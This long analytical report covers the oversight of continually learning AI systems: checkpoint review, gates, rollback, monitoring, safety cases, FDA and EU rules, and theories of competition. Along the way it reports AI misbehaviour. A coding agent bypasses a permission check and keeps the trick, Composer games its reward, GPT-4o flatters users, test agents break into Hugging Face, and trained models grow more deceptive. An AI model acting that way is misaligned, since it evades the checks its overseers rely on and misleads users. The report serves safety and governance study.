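Suppose a careful review takes five testers two working days each, or 80 hours. Reviewing five updates a year would take 400 hours, while reviewing 1,750 would take 140,000 hours, or about 78 full-time testers. A large company could afford that, but the delay would be a bigger problem. If Cursor waited 48 hours for each review before collecting more data, it could release only about 165 checkpoints a year. If it kept training during each review, it would produce about ten newer checkpoints in that time, all trained on data from an outdated version.

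A one-hour review of each checkpoint would be affordable, since it would take roughly one full-time job spread over days and nights. But the reviewer would usually have little to find, because consecutive checkpoints barely differ. If a model answers 90% of 1,000 test questions correctly, the standard error of the difference between two such results is about 1.3 percentage points, which is too large to reliably detect a real loss of 0.3 points. The test would need about 80,000 questions for that loss to be twice the standard error, or somewhat fewer if both checkpoints answered the same questions.

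Reviewing the accumulated change once a week would be more informative. At this pace, the developer would make about 34 releases a week, and a loss of 0.3 points at each would add up to about 10 points, which a 1,000-question test would easily detect. Fifty-two reviews of 80 hours each would take 4,160 hours a year, or a little over two full-time jobs. Individual changes would still go live unreviewed, and a bad one might affect users for a week, so the developer would also need an automatic gate.

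### Small losses that a gate can miss

Suppose a company tests how often its chatbot corrects a user's false claim. The original version does so 90% of the time, and each new checkpoint does slightly worse because users prefer agreement. One possible gate rejects a checkpoint that scores more than one percentage point below the previous one. Another rejects a checkpoint that scores more than two points below the original. The table shows what each gate would do if every earlier checkpoint had been released, assuming no measurement error.

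| Release | Score | Loss since previous release | Gate using previous version | Loss since original | Gate using original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90.0% | n/a | n/a | n/a | n/a |
| 1 | 89.7% | 0.3 | Accepts | 0.3 | Accepts |
| 6 | 88.2% | 0.3 | Accepts | 1.8 | Accepts |
| 7 | 87.9% | 0.3 | Accepts | 2.1 | Rejects |
| 34 | 79.8% | 0.3 | Accepts | 10.2 | Rejects |

Over *n* releases, the first gate can allow a total loss of *n* times its limit. The second gate would leave the sixth release in service until the company fixed the training.

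The test must also stay the same. Gong, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI*, measure the change in a risk *r* at each update as

Δ*r*ₜ = *r*(*S*ₜ₊₁; *J*\*, *E*\*) − *r*(*S*ₜ; *J*\*, *E*\*)

where *S*ₜ is the system before the update, *J*\* is a fixed evaluator and *E*\* is a fixed set of conditions. Because the evaluator and conditions do not change, the successive differences add up to the total change since the start. If the evaluator changes too, that sum no longer measures the system alone.

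Many tests use a language model as the judge, and a developer might retrain that judge on the system's own replies. Suppose the judge becomes 0.3 points more lenient with each release, while the chatbot's behavior gets worse by the same amount. The chatbot's score stays at 90.0%, and a gate that compares it with the original version's old score will accept every release. The developer can solve this by running the saved original version through the current test. By the seventh release, the judge would give the original 92.1%, revealing that the chatbot had fallen 2.1 points behind it.

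A fixed reference can also block changes that the developer wants. Cursor Tab's improved model made 21% fewer suggestions, so a gate that required a steady number of suggestions would have rejected it. Someone has to decide when to replace the reference version. If software replaced it automatically every month, a gate with a two-point limit could still allow a loss of 24 points in a year. Comparisons also can't detect a decline in a quality that the company does not test. OpenAI could have compared HH with GG, or with the first GPT‑4o, and still missed the flattery because its launch tests did not measure sycophancy.

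### Automatic gates and staged release

An automatic gate applies the same standard at all hours and can run thousands of tests on every checkpoint. It is well suited to catching known faults, such as code that no longer runs, but it can make a system less safe if it selects for the wrong thing. Gong and colleagues give the example of two equally likely updates that would cause harmful actions 10% and 30% of the time. Choosing between them at random gives an average of 20%, so a gate that always selects the second, perhaps because it completes more tasks, adds ten percentage points. A developer can measure this effect only by keeping the rejected updates and testing them too.

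Composer's evaluations apparently missed the model's habit of asking questions to avoid risky edits, since Jackson and colleagues credit monitoring with catching it. Cursor could add the edit rate to its tests, but the next fault may not affect that rate.

In a staged release, the developer gives a change to a small share of users first and expands it if nothing goes wrong. This limits how many people are exposed to a fault. Suppose a chatbot has 500 million users and a new version seriously harms one in every 10,000 people who use it. A first stage covering 1% of users would harm about 500 people instead of 50,000. But the average rating would hardly move, so the company would have to look for those 500 people specifically. OpenAI put HH through a stage like this, and the results made the company more confident in it.

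A short stage also misses harms that take weeks to develop, but lengthening it slows the loop. Developers can test a new version without exposing users to it by running it on copies of real requests and withholding its answers. Gong and colleagues recommend this method, called shadow execution, for comparing updates before they take effect. It can reveal crashes or forbidden actions, but it cannot produce the user reactions that a system like Composer's trains on.

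### Monitoring and rollback

Monitoring can find faults that no test anticipated, but somebody has to respond to them. OpenAI tightened its rules for monitoring and response after July 2026, when agents it was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes the new system, in which classifiers examine a model's internal activity at each token and automated investigators check suspicious cases for signs such as data theft or attempts to bypass safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. Staff then have another 30 minutes to establish that a likely serious violation is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they can't. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

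Under the newer rule, doubt is enough to stop the activity, whereas in 2025 testers who felt that something was wrong with HH could not stop its launch without stronger evidence. But the rule covers security violations by models that use tools, where a pause mainly delays research. A company may be less willing to pause a popular consumer product over a tone that seems wrong.

Rollback limits how long a fault lasts, but it cannot undo what people already did after following bad advice from HH over the weekend. It also requires a good earlier version, and GG, which OpenAI restored, was still sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to the hospital and three died. The cases do not show how many of these people would have had a crisis anyway, or how much any one version contributed.

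In a learning loop, a faulty version also leaves data behind. If Cursor restored Monday's checkpoint but trained it on user reactions to Tuesday's faulty one, the fault might return. Gong and colleagues therefore recommend recording where each update came from, who or what verified it, and which later changes depend on it. The developer can then isolate or retest the affected parts and keep the rest.

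David Robinson, a safety lead who left OpenAI in October 2026, objects to relying on correction after release at all. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’* quotes his argument that this approach "guarantees periodic failures". His objection is strongest where a failure could be severe or irreversible. A bad code suggestion wastes a few seconds of a programmer's time, and Cursor can reasonably learn from millions of them. An agent that can delete a customer's database needs more checks before its update goes live, even if its developer can quickly restore the old version.

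### Who proposes and who approves

The same people or software should not both propose a change and approve it. Gong and colleagues recommend giving approval to an authority that the proposed update cannot modify or replace. Under this rule, a coding agent may suggest new skills but may not edit the security tests or expand its own permissions. Adding a second judge does not guarantee independent review, because both judges may miss the same problems.

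OpenAI's process in April 2025 involved several teams but did not effectively separate them. The Model Behavior team could object to HH but evidently could not block it. Turley oversaw the update, and his product team treated the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT as an important measure. Neither OpenAI nor the newspaper has named the person who made the final decision.

The company's July 2026 reorganization moved its safety teams under a single vice president of research and safety. Chen argued that safety work needed an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and launches. Safety staff who join a project early can prevent faults that a final reviewer would find too late. But the executive responsible for research progress now also oversees the people who might stop it.

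### OpenAI's safety-case proposal

On September 28, 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a more formal kind of approval, requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Developers of aircraft and nuclear plants already use safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, about a system's risks. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI capability brings behavior that is hard to predict.

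The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes an approval process that OpenAI has proposed for frontier AI training in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. Several senior managers, including a research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist, would review the safety case, and each would have a veto. The managers responsible for a training run would also be accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews would take this into account. The run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. Developers would also track every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or scoring other models, so that they could remove its effects.

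A run is easier to stop when each reviewer can veto it alone. If each of three reviewers independently has a 50% chance of spotting a serious fault, at least one will spot it 87.5% of the time (1 − 0.5³). But if they all rely on a document that omits the relevant test, their judgments are not independent, and three reviewers may be little more likely than one to spot the fault. OpenAI's reviewers had this problem in 2025 because none of them had a sycophancy score to look at.

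The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that OpenAI also suggested technical rules, including manual checks of training data, penalties for models that exploit their tests, and records of agents' actions that nobody can alter. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or public deployment, so they would not have covered the decision to launch HH.

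For a system like Composer, this kind of approval would apply to the training process rather than to each checkpoint. Managers could review the reward, the tests and the rollback plan, then let software release the next hundred versions. The loop would remain closed, because they would not have judged any of those versions. But they could require releases to pause if the edit rate or another measure left an agreed range, and to resume only with their approval.

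OpenAI had introduced safety cases by November 2026, and it hired four outside organizations to assess its safeguards during training and internal use. One of them, Apollo Research, planned to have six people work inside the company for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI could ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it was unfavorable. These terms partly answer Georgetown Law's complaint about verification, although the assessments concern different risks. Thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the terms also fall short of Altman's earlier pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal and explain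 how it limits the conclusions.

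## Rules that approve future changes in advance

Neither regulators nor a company's managers can examine every version of a product that changes daily. Product laws mostly avoid this problem by assuming that the product will stay the same. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA evaluates a medical device at one point in time, expects it to remain largely unchanged, and generally requires a new submission when the manufacturer needs to change it.

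A regulator can instead approve a range of future changes in a single decision. Suppose a company sells software that finds fractures in X-rays. The regulator could let the company retrain the software whenever it likes, provided each new version still finds at least 92% of the fractures in a fixed test set. The regulator would then have reviewed the rule but not the individual versions. If the company automates both the test and the release of versions that pass, the software can change with the regulator's permission and without a human reviewing each new version.

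### Change control plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorizes medical devices, calls this arrangement a predetermined change control plan. The FDA proposed the idea in 2019, and Congress gave these plans a legal basis in 2022. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). It is not binding, and a manufacturer can still submit each significant change separately.

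A plan has three parts. The description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The modification protocol sets out how it will develop, test and release each one, including the results a new version must achieve. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks. The previous edition had the same three parts, and in *Final Guidance* (2025), an FDA webinar on that edition, officials explained that the impact assessment should compare each modified version with the unmodified device and consider the combined effect of all the changes. A manufacturer therefore can't justify a version merely by showing that it is almost as good as the last one.

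The webinar's main example is an imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan lets the manufacturer retrain it to work faster, as long as sensitivity (the share of cancers it finds) and specificity (the share of healthy tissue it doesn't highlight) stay above set levels. Retraining makes the system 20% faster and leaves its accuracy unchanged, so the manufacturer can release the new version without asking the FDA. The manufacturer then wants to change the dose of the imaging drug used with the system. The plan doesn't mention doses, and the change could affect safety, so the manufacturer has to make a new submission.

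A listed change also falls outside the plan if the manufacturer did not follow the agreed methods or the new version missed the agreed results. No plan can give a device a new intended use. The FDA recommends that plans contain only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, which excludes an open-ended promise to keep learning from patients. Changing the plan itself generally requires another submission.

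The guidance covers devices that update themselves automatically. A manufacturer must state whether people or software will make each change, and whether it will apply everywhere or only at particular sites, such as one hospital. For automatic changes, the FDA suggests limiting how much the device can change, and it strongly encourages manufacturers to discuss such plans with the agency before submitting them. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* states that an authorized plan "is not blanket permission for autonomous learning".

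### Whether self-updating devices are in use

There is no clear public example of an authorized device that changes itself in use without a person approving the new version. AI devices on the market are generally locked after authorization, according to *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026). The known updates under plans approved in advance look like ordinary releases. One was an update to Fibresolve, which helps diagnose a lung disease. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the retrained version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original, on patients whose data was not used in training. It also had to do no worse than the previous version in subgroups of patients.

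Few AI devices have a predetermined change control plan. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that researchers found plans for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorized from 2023 to 2025. An exception could also go unnoticed, because the public summaries omit much of what a plan contains. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* examined 34 radiology devices with plans and found that their public summaries did not describe continuous performance monitoring or any change in the data that would trigger retraining.

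Afdideh and colleagues built software that could carry out such a plan, and tested it on a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. After each round of retraining, the software accepts the new version, accepts it with conditions, sends it to clinicians for review, or rejects it. The original model had a sensitivity of 72.3%. The seventh retrained version had a sensitivity of 70.2%, which was above the fixed minimum but too far below the original, so the software sent it for review. The tenth version, which was trained on deliberately corrupted data, had a sensitivity of 42.8%, and the software rejected it.

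The software accepted the ninth version, whose sensitivity rose to 82.4%, even though its specificity fell from 93.3% to 85.6%. The share of patients without sepsis whom it wrongly flagged therefore more than doubled, from 6.7% to 14.4%. Doctors might accept that many false alarms to catch more cases, or they might start ignoring the alarms. The rule required a specificity of only 60%, so no one had to judge whether the trade-off was worthwhile before the version was accepted. Afdideh and colleagues call their thresholds illustrative, and a real plan would presumably be stricter, but a regulator who approves a plan also approves every trade-off its thresholds permit.

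Future changes to devices built on language models would be harder to plan. The FDA does not appear to have authorized any generative AI device by June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. The law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that such devices may change through updates to the underlying model. If another company makes that model, the device manufacturer may be unable to describe its future changes. In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate these devices. Crowell and Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that one option is to accept more uncertainty before release and rely more on monitoring afterward.

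### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act applies the same idea to many more products. Its strictest rules for AI systems cover high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The provider, usually the company that develops the system, must put it through a conformity assessment before sale to show that it meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Under Article 3, a change is substantial if

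it was not planned in the initial assessment, *and* it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

Under Article 43, when a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined at the initial assessment do not count as substantial. The technical documentation must describe these changes in detail, along with the measures that will keep the system compliant.

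Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and retrains it every month on which applicants recruiters chose to interview. If the company has documented the monthly retraining and set limits on accuracy and on differences in how the software ranks men and women, a new version within those limits needs no new assessment. Using the software to decide whom to dismiss would need a new assessment, because that changes its purpose.

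For most high-risk uses outside regulated products, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment itself. The provider therefore both sets and checks the range of permitted changes, though EU authorities can inspect the documentation later. In contrast, the FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before authorizing the device. Afdideh and colleagues add that it is still unclear which modifications count as substantial, and that no EU instrument yet sets up a procedure equivalent to the FDA's.

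Article 15 requires a provider to eliminate the risk that a learning system's biased outputs will influence its later inputs, or reduce that risk as far as possible, and to take measures against any such feedback loops that remain. The hiring software could easily create such a loop. If it ranks women too low, recruiters will interview fewer of them, and the next month's data will make women look like weaker candidates. The company could reduce the effect by having recruiters interview some applicants without seeing the ranking. But Article 15 covers only high-risk systems, so it does not generally apply to a news recommender, a coding assistant or an ordinary chatbot.

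None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in 2026, and according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Act generally exempts systems already on the market before the relevant date unless their design later changes significantly. A provider could release hiring software in 2026, retrain it every month, and argue that it remains exempt because retraining changes its weights but not its design.

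### When a general-purpose model needs a new assessment

The EU has separate rules, already in force, for general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The strictest apply to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Their providers must assess and reduce severe risks, such as help with biological weapons. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model that the same provider trains further still counts as the same model, so a daily update doesn't start the process again.

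The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way to show compliance, has a more useful trigger for reassessment. A signatory reports why it considers a model's risks acceptable. It must update the report and the underlying assessment if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its reasons no longer hold. The Code's examples of changes that could cause this include further training, new tools and more computing power per answer. If the cause is a deliberate change the company made to the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing that change. It must also update the report on its most capable models every six months, with some exceptions.

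Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification uses more than a third as much computing as training the original did.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Large companies must include a summary of their risk assessments. The law leaves large developers to explain, in their published safety frameworks, how they decide when a modification is substantial. New York's amended RAISE Act takes a similar approach and takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

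### A chatbot retrained every day

Suppose a company trained a chatbot with 3 × 10²⁶ calculations and now retrains it every day on users' reactions. At its last full assessment, the chatbot refused 98% of requests for help with biological weapons. In its report, the company calls the risk acceptable as long as the refusal rate stays at 95% or above. Users dislike refusals, so each update lowers the rate by 0.02 percentage points.

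A standard estimate of training computation is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. If the model has 100 billion weights and trains on a billion tokens a day, each daily update takes 6 × 10²⁰ calculations, or 0.0002% of the original training. The table shows when different triggers would take effect, assuming perfect measurement.

| Trigger | What the company compares | When it takes effect |
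|---|---|---|
| EU Code: justification no longer holds | Current refusal rate with the 95% in its report | Day 151 |
| EU Code: regular update | Current model with its last report | After six months, when the rate is about 94.4% |
| EU guidelines: a third of original computing, if another company does the retraining | Total computing since release | After about 457 years |
| California, if the company's framework sets a limit of one point since the previous version | Today's model with yesterday's | Never |
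| California, if the framework sets a limit of one point since the last published report | Today's model with the reported one | Day 51 |

A legal trigger, like an automatic gate, can miss any number of small updates if it compares each version only with the previous one. A trigger based on computing can miss them too, because a small amount of training can change how a model behaves. The Code's main trigger catches the decline because the company has to check whether its original argument still holds. The company would then have to withhold the day 151 update until it completed a new assessment, which would interrupt the daily cycle.

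One day's change would be too small to measure reliably, so the company would notice the decline only if it kept running the same test for weeks. A chatbot that became a little more flattering every day might never trigger these rules, because they focus on severe, large-scale harm.

### Changes that leave the model alone

The company could also change the chatbot's abilities without retraining it. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, argue that rules based on a model's abilities at release become less effective as more of the improvement comes from elsewhere. They call such improvements non-model gains and divide them into three kinds:

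- Inference gains come from spending more computing on each answer. With one such technique, a model with four billion weights performed about as well as OpenAI's larger o3-mini.
- Systems gains come from tools, prompts, specialized training and combinations of agents. Google's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, found a previously unknown security flaw.
- Asset gains come from resources the model's developer does not have, such as classified data.

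A model's developer can do some testing before release, but cannot anticipate everything that thousands of other companies will build with it. Goemans and colleagues therefore want rules for models and also for the systems built on them, the companies that run those systems, agents and cloud services. Nine of the eleven researchers work at Google DeepMind, which would share responsibility with other companies under this approach.

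They treat continual learning as a future problem, but warn that it could make a safe model unsafe through bad user data or forgotten safety training. Cursor already retrains Composer every few hours, which suggests that this future has partly arrived. Their argument also concerns a system's abilities, but many of the faults that loops produce are changes in how it tends to behave. A model that learns to flatter has not gained a dangerous ability, so a test of its maximum abilities could miss the change.

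Goemans and colleagues argue that more people can get access to dangerous abilities as ordinary models improve, even if the best models keep their lead. They are answering the objection that the underlying model still limits what any addition can achieve. On this view, a regulator who controls models at or near the frontier still controls most of the danger, because Big Sleep and most other striking examples used such models.

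Several existing rules already cover more than the model version. The FDA authorizes a whole device, the EU's high-risk rules cover a whole system, and the Code of Practice lists new tools and extra computing as possible reasons for a new assessment. These rules may still need better triggers and enforcement.

This reply works well when one company controls both the model and the changes, but less well when an agent builds up its own notes and tools at a customer's business. The model's developer has to reassess the risk if it learns of a serious problem, but it may never see what the agent has saved. The business can see what the agent has saved, but neither the EU's rules for general-purpose models nor California's law requires the business to assess the changes, unless the agent has a high-risk use or falls under another product law.

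## Does automatic learning take the choice of objectives away from developers?

A manager or regulator who approves future changes in advance has to know what those changes should achieve. In an ordinary release, the developer decides that. One argument holds that closed loops pass this decision to the market:

1. A closed loop moves a system's behavior toward whatever raises the measured signal, such as clicks or accepted suggestions.
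2. Users, not developers, produce that signal.
3. Nobody judges the particular changes that result.
4. Competition makes it costly for a developer to slow the loop.
5. Therefore the market, rather than the developer, comes to set what the system aims at.

Each of the four premises fits some real system, though none fits all of them.

### How closely behavior follows the signal

Meta's chatbot said goodbye more often because goodbyes received heart reactions, so behavior clearly can follow the training signal. But it follows imperfectly, because training reinforces only what the model already does occasionally, and an automatic gate can block changes that would raise the signal.

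Gong and colleagues describe a coding agent that gets around a permission check, finishes its task with a high score and saves the trick as a reusable skill. The developer writes the gate that determines whether the system keeps the skill. A gate that scores only task completion will keep it, while one that includes a security check can reject it.

The word "aims" is also too strong. A model trained to earn clicks may behave in ways that earn them without trying to. In *Low-stakes alignment*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks his research might have reached a dead end if he had assumed that models try to do well on their training objective. The weaker claim that the loop favors behavior that raises the signal is enough for the argument.

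### What users decide and what developers decide

Users' reactions count only in the way the developer's formula counts them. Suppose a chatbot's reward is

*R* = *wu* + (1 − *w*)*g*

where *u* is users' average rating of a reply, *g* is its score against the developer's written guidelines, and *w* is the weight on users' ratings.

| Reply | Users' rating | Guideline score | Reward if *w* = 0.5 | Reward if *w* = 0.6 |
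|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Flattering | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.74 |

The developer can make training favor either reply by choosing *w*. But suppose *w* is 0.5 and users grow less patient with candor, so their rating of the candid reply falls to 0.45. The reply's reward then falls to 0.675, and training starts to favor the flattering reply, although nobody has changed the formula.

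As *w* approaches 1, the developer's choice of objective shrinks to the decision to follow users. Similarly, a bookseller who always reorders last week's bestsellers has chosen a rule that lets customers decide which books the shop stocks.

That doesn't mean users have chosen an objective. A programmer who accepts a suggestion wants that piece of code, and isn't asking for other programmers to see more like it. The few Meta users who gave hearts had most of the influence without seeking it. A developer can lose control of a system's behavior without anyone else gaining it. For example, probably no user wanted a chatbot that said goodbye mid-conversation.

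### Whether the missing review makes the difference

Lyft's matching algorithm updates itself all day with no person examining the updates, yet Lyft still sets its objective. By contrast, people reviewed the flattering GPT‑4o update at several stages, and OpenAI launched it largely because users liked it. So a loop can close while the developer keeps the objective, and users' approval can become the objective in practice without a closed loop. (Who is to blame for an unreviewed change, the question behind the responsibility gap, is separate again.)

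The lack of review affects how long a fault lasts more than it affects who chooses the objectives. A developer can always rewrite the reward or stop the loop, and Cursor did change Composer's reward. This is a strong objection to the claim that developers have lost the choice. But Cursor acted only after Composer had learned the unwanted behavior, and OpenAI withdrew its update only after users had complained. If a loop releases a version every five hours and staff take two weeks to notice a fault, about 67 versions will go out in the meantime. The power to rewrite the reward is also of little use against a fault that nobody measures.

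### The case for letting the learner decide

Behdin and colleagues, who argue that deployed systems should keep learning, also think developers should give up more control over updates. They identify four sources of change after release that call for continued learning:

- **The system's own actions.** A recommender that keeps suggesting one kind of content changes what its users like.
- **Outside conditions.** Seasons pass, hardware wears out, and markets and regulations shift.
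- **Goals.** The people responsible for a system change their priorities, add safety limits or give it new abilities.
- **Novelty.** Situations arise that never occurred in training, including rare disasters that the system may treat as impossible.

Developers usually freeze a trained policy, and experts decide when it has declined enough to need retraining. Behdin and colleagues want the learner to decide when and how to update, without human intervention. In their simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, a fixed policy fails as friction builds up, while one that keeps learning maintains its performance.

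The proposal applies only to "measurable deployment," which has two conditions. The system must lack the capacity or resources to find the best policy, and after release it must still receive a reward that its developer can trust. A checkers program that has solved the game fails the first condition because it has nothing left to learn. A robot vacuum cleaner may fail the second, because it may get plenty of feedback in a factory full of sensors but very little in a home, and a worn sensor could make that feedback inaccurate.

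Behdin and colleagues respond to the safety concern by arguing that fixed policies are no safer. A developer can test a fixed policy thoroughly, but the world then changes, so the policy either degrades unsafely or needs human intervention, which carries its own risks. They would monitor a learning system continuously and keep a fallback policy ready. They add that such a system might adapt to new safety rules without training from scratch.

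This argument is persuasive for some systems. On MSN's homepage, where policies became outdated within days, a slow reviewer would have done more harm than good. But the argument depends heavily on the reward being trustworthy. Behdin and colleagues give click-through rates, revenue and suggestion acceptance rates as examples of reliable feedback. Acceptance rates can favor short, easy suggestions, as GitHub found, and clicks can favor clickbait. These signals can be poor measures of what anyone wanted, even though they accurately record what users did.

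A reward can also become unreliable. Composer's reward may have tracked good work until the model learned to avoid a penalty by making broken tool calls. A check before release therefore can't establish that the reward will keep measuring performance accurately in deployment, so someone has to keep checking it even if no one reviews the updates.

The proposal leaves the choice of objective largely with people. Behdin and colleagues write that designers or other stakeholders often impose changes in goals. Their learner would determine how to pursue a good result, but not what counts as one.

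### When later training can correct mistakes

Christiano explains more exactly when continued training is enough. He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions and care only about average behavior over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. When conditions change in such a situation, the system may behave badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before it does much damage.

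Let ρ be the most that one decision can cost, *T* the total number of decisions, and *k* the number the system makes before training catches up with a given decision. The goal is to keep the total loss, compared with a system that always acts as people want, below a constant times

ρ*k*√*T*

Since √*T* grows more slowly than *T*, the limit on the average loss per decision keeps falling. The table shows this limit for a support assistant after a million decisions, taking the constant as 1.

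| Most that one decision can cost | Decisions before training catches up | Limit on average loss per decision |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 100 | $0.10 |
| $1 | 1,000 | $1 |
| $10,000 | 100 | $1,000 |

If a review makes the loop ten times slower, the limit in the first row rises to the one in the second. That limit equals the full cost of a bad decision, so it provides no guarantee. This is a good reason to skip the review where mistakes are cheap. The third row could describe an agent that can delete a customer's database. The limit there totals a billion dollars, which is too high to be reassuring.

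Christiano's argument has three main assumptions: AI systems cannot quickly corrupt their own training, they cannot seize resources from people, and training keeps up with new data roughly as well as it does in simpler mathematical settings. The limit is proven for losses with a single smooth valley. Christiano gives informal reasons to expect something similar for neural networks, whose losses have a more complicated shape.

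Christiano's derivation also assumes that the developer has a perfect objective, so it can't show that users' reactions are a suitable one. He studies low-stakes situations because they isolate the problem of finding a good objective. If the reward favors flattery, further training will produce more flattery, even if each reply matters little.

The delay can also be much longer than the time between updates. If a chatbot's encouragement harms a user six months later, that harm cannot inform training before then, even if the company releases a new version every five hours. Christiano himself warns that a world of small decisions can still be dangerous, because it could deteriorate in "a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand.

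### What happens when sellers compete for approval

The argument's claim about competition partly concerns what wins customers. El and Zou tested this in their Moloch's Bargain experiments, in which models became more deceptive as they got better at winning over simulated audiences.

El and Zou gave real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles to two open models, each with eight billion weights. For each item, a model wrote competing messages, and 20 simulated people with different biographies chose between them. One method trained the model to imitate the message most of the audience preferred. The other also trained it to predict what the audience thought of each message. They then compared the trained and original models on 1,024 new items per task, and used GPT‑4o to look for deception and other harms.

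A "6.3% increase in sales" in this study means that the trained model won 56.3% of its contests with the original, where an even match would be 50%. The headline figures for sales and elections also combine results from different training runs. For sales, they pair the 6.3% gain with a 14.0% rise in deceptive claims, but the model with that gain made 5.7% more deceptive claims. The table gives results from the same training run for each task, using the second training method. It counts misrepresented products in the sales task and disinformation in the other two.

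| Task | Model | Contests won against original | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selling products | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Selling products | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Winning votes | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Winning votes | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Engaging an audience | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Engaging an audience | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

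For Llama's sales messages, the increase is about three more deceptive messages in 1,024. For Qwen's social media posts, it is about 32 in 1,024, which is harder to dismiss. But Llama's social media posts became less deceptive while winning more contests.

El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. On average, misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18.0% and populist rhetoric by 19.3%. Election disinformation did not change, and encouragement of harmful behavior fell by 5.7%. The effect therefore depends on the audience and on the kind of harm.

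El and Zou also showed real people pairs of product descriptions, and people chose the trained Llama model's description in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%). Its persuasiveness carried over to people almost exactly. But the participants didn't buy anything, so they couldn't return a product that didn't match its description, leave a bad review or sue. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might punish made-up claims.

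A supplier can also limit what its customers compete on. When El and Zou tried to train GPT‑4o mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected their election material. They found no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

### Whether competition works like natural selection

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues more broadly that competition will subject AI agents to natural selection. Natural selection occurs wherever individuals vary, later individuals resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. In his view, AI agents will meet these conditions because companies build different agents, copy the successful ones and drop the rest.

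Selection tends to produce selfish behavior, which Hendrycks defines as behavior that spreads an agent's own design at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, so it will generally do better. Companies will also remove human checks after months without a problem, because checks cost money. Less scrupulous developers will outcompete those who build agents that put people first.

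Hendrycks points to the Price equation, a general description of how a trait changes under selection. When copies are exact, the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next is

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*)/*w̄*

where *z* is an individual's value of the trait, *w* is its number of copies, *w̄* is the average number of copies, and the covariance is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. Suppose half of all agents break a rule in 10% of their tasks and the other half never do, for an average of 5%. If each rule-breaker leaves 1.2 copies and each of the others 0.8, the average rises to 6%. If businesses drop agents that they catch breaking the rule, so that the two numbers swap, it falls to 4%. The equation covers both cases, so it gives no reason to expect the first.

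In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich base their criticism on this gap. Dogs meet all three conditions for natural selection, but many breeds are gentle and obedient because people chose which dogs could reproduce. AI systems are domesticated in the same sense, since companies decide which models to develop and release. Their traits therefore depend on what the breeders want. Those traits may still be dangerous, because an army could breed AI systems to kill.

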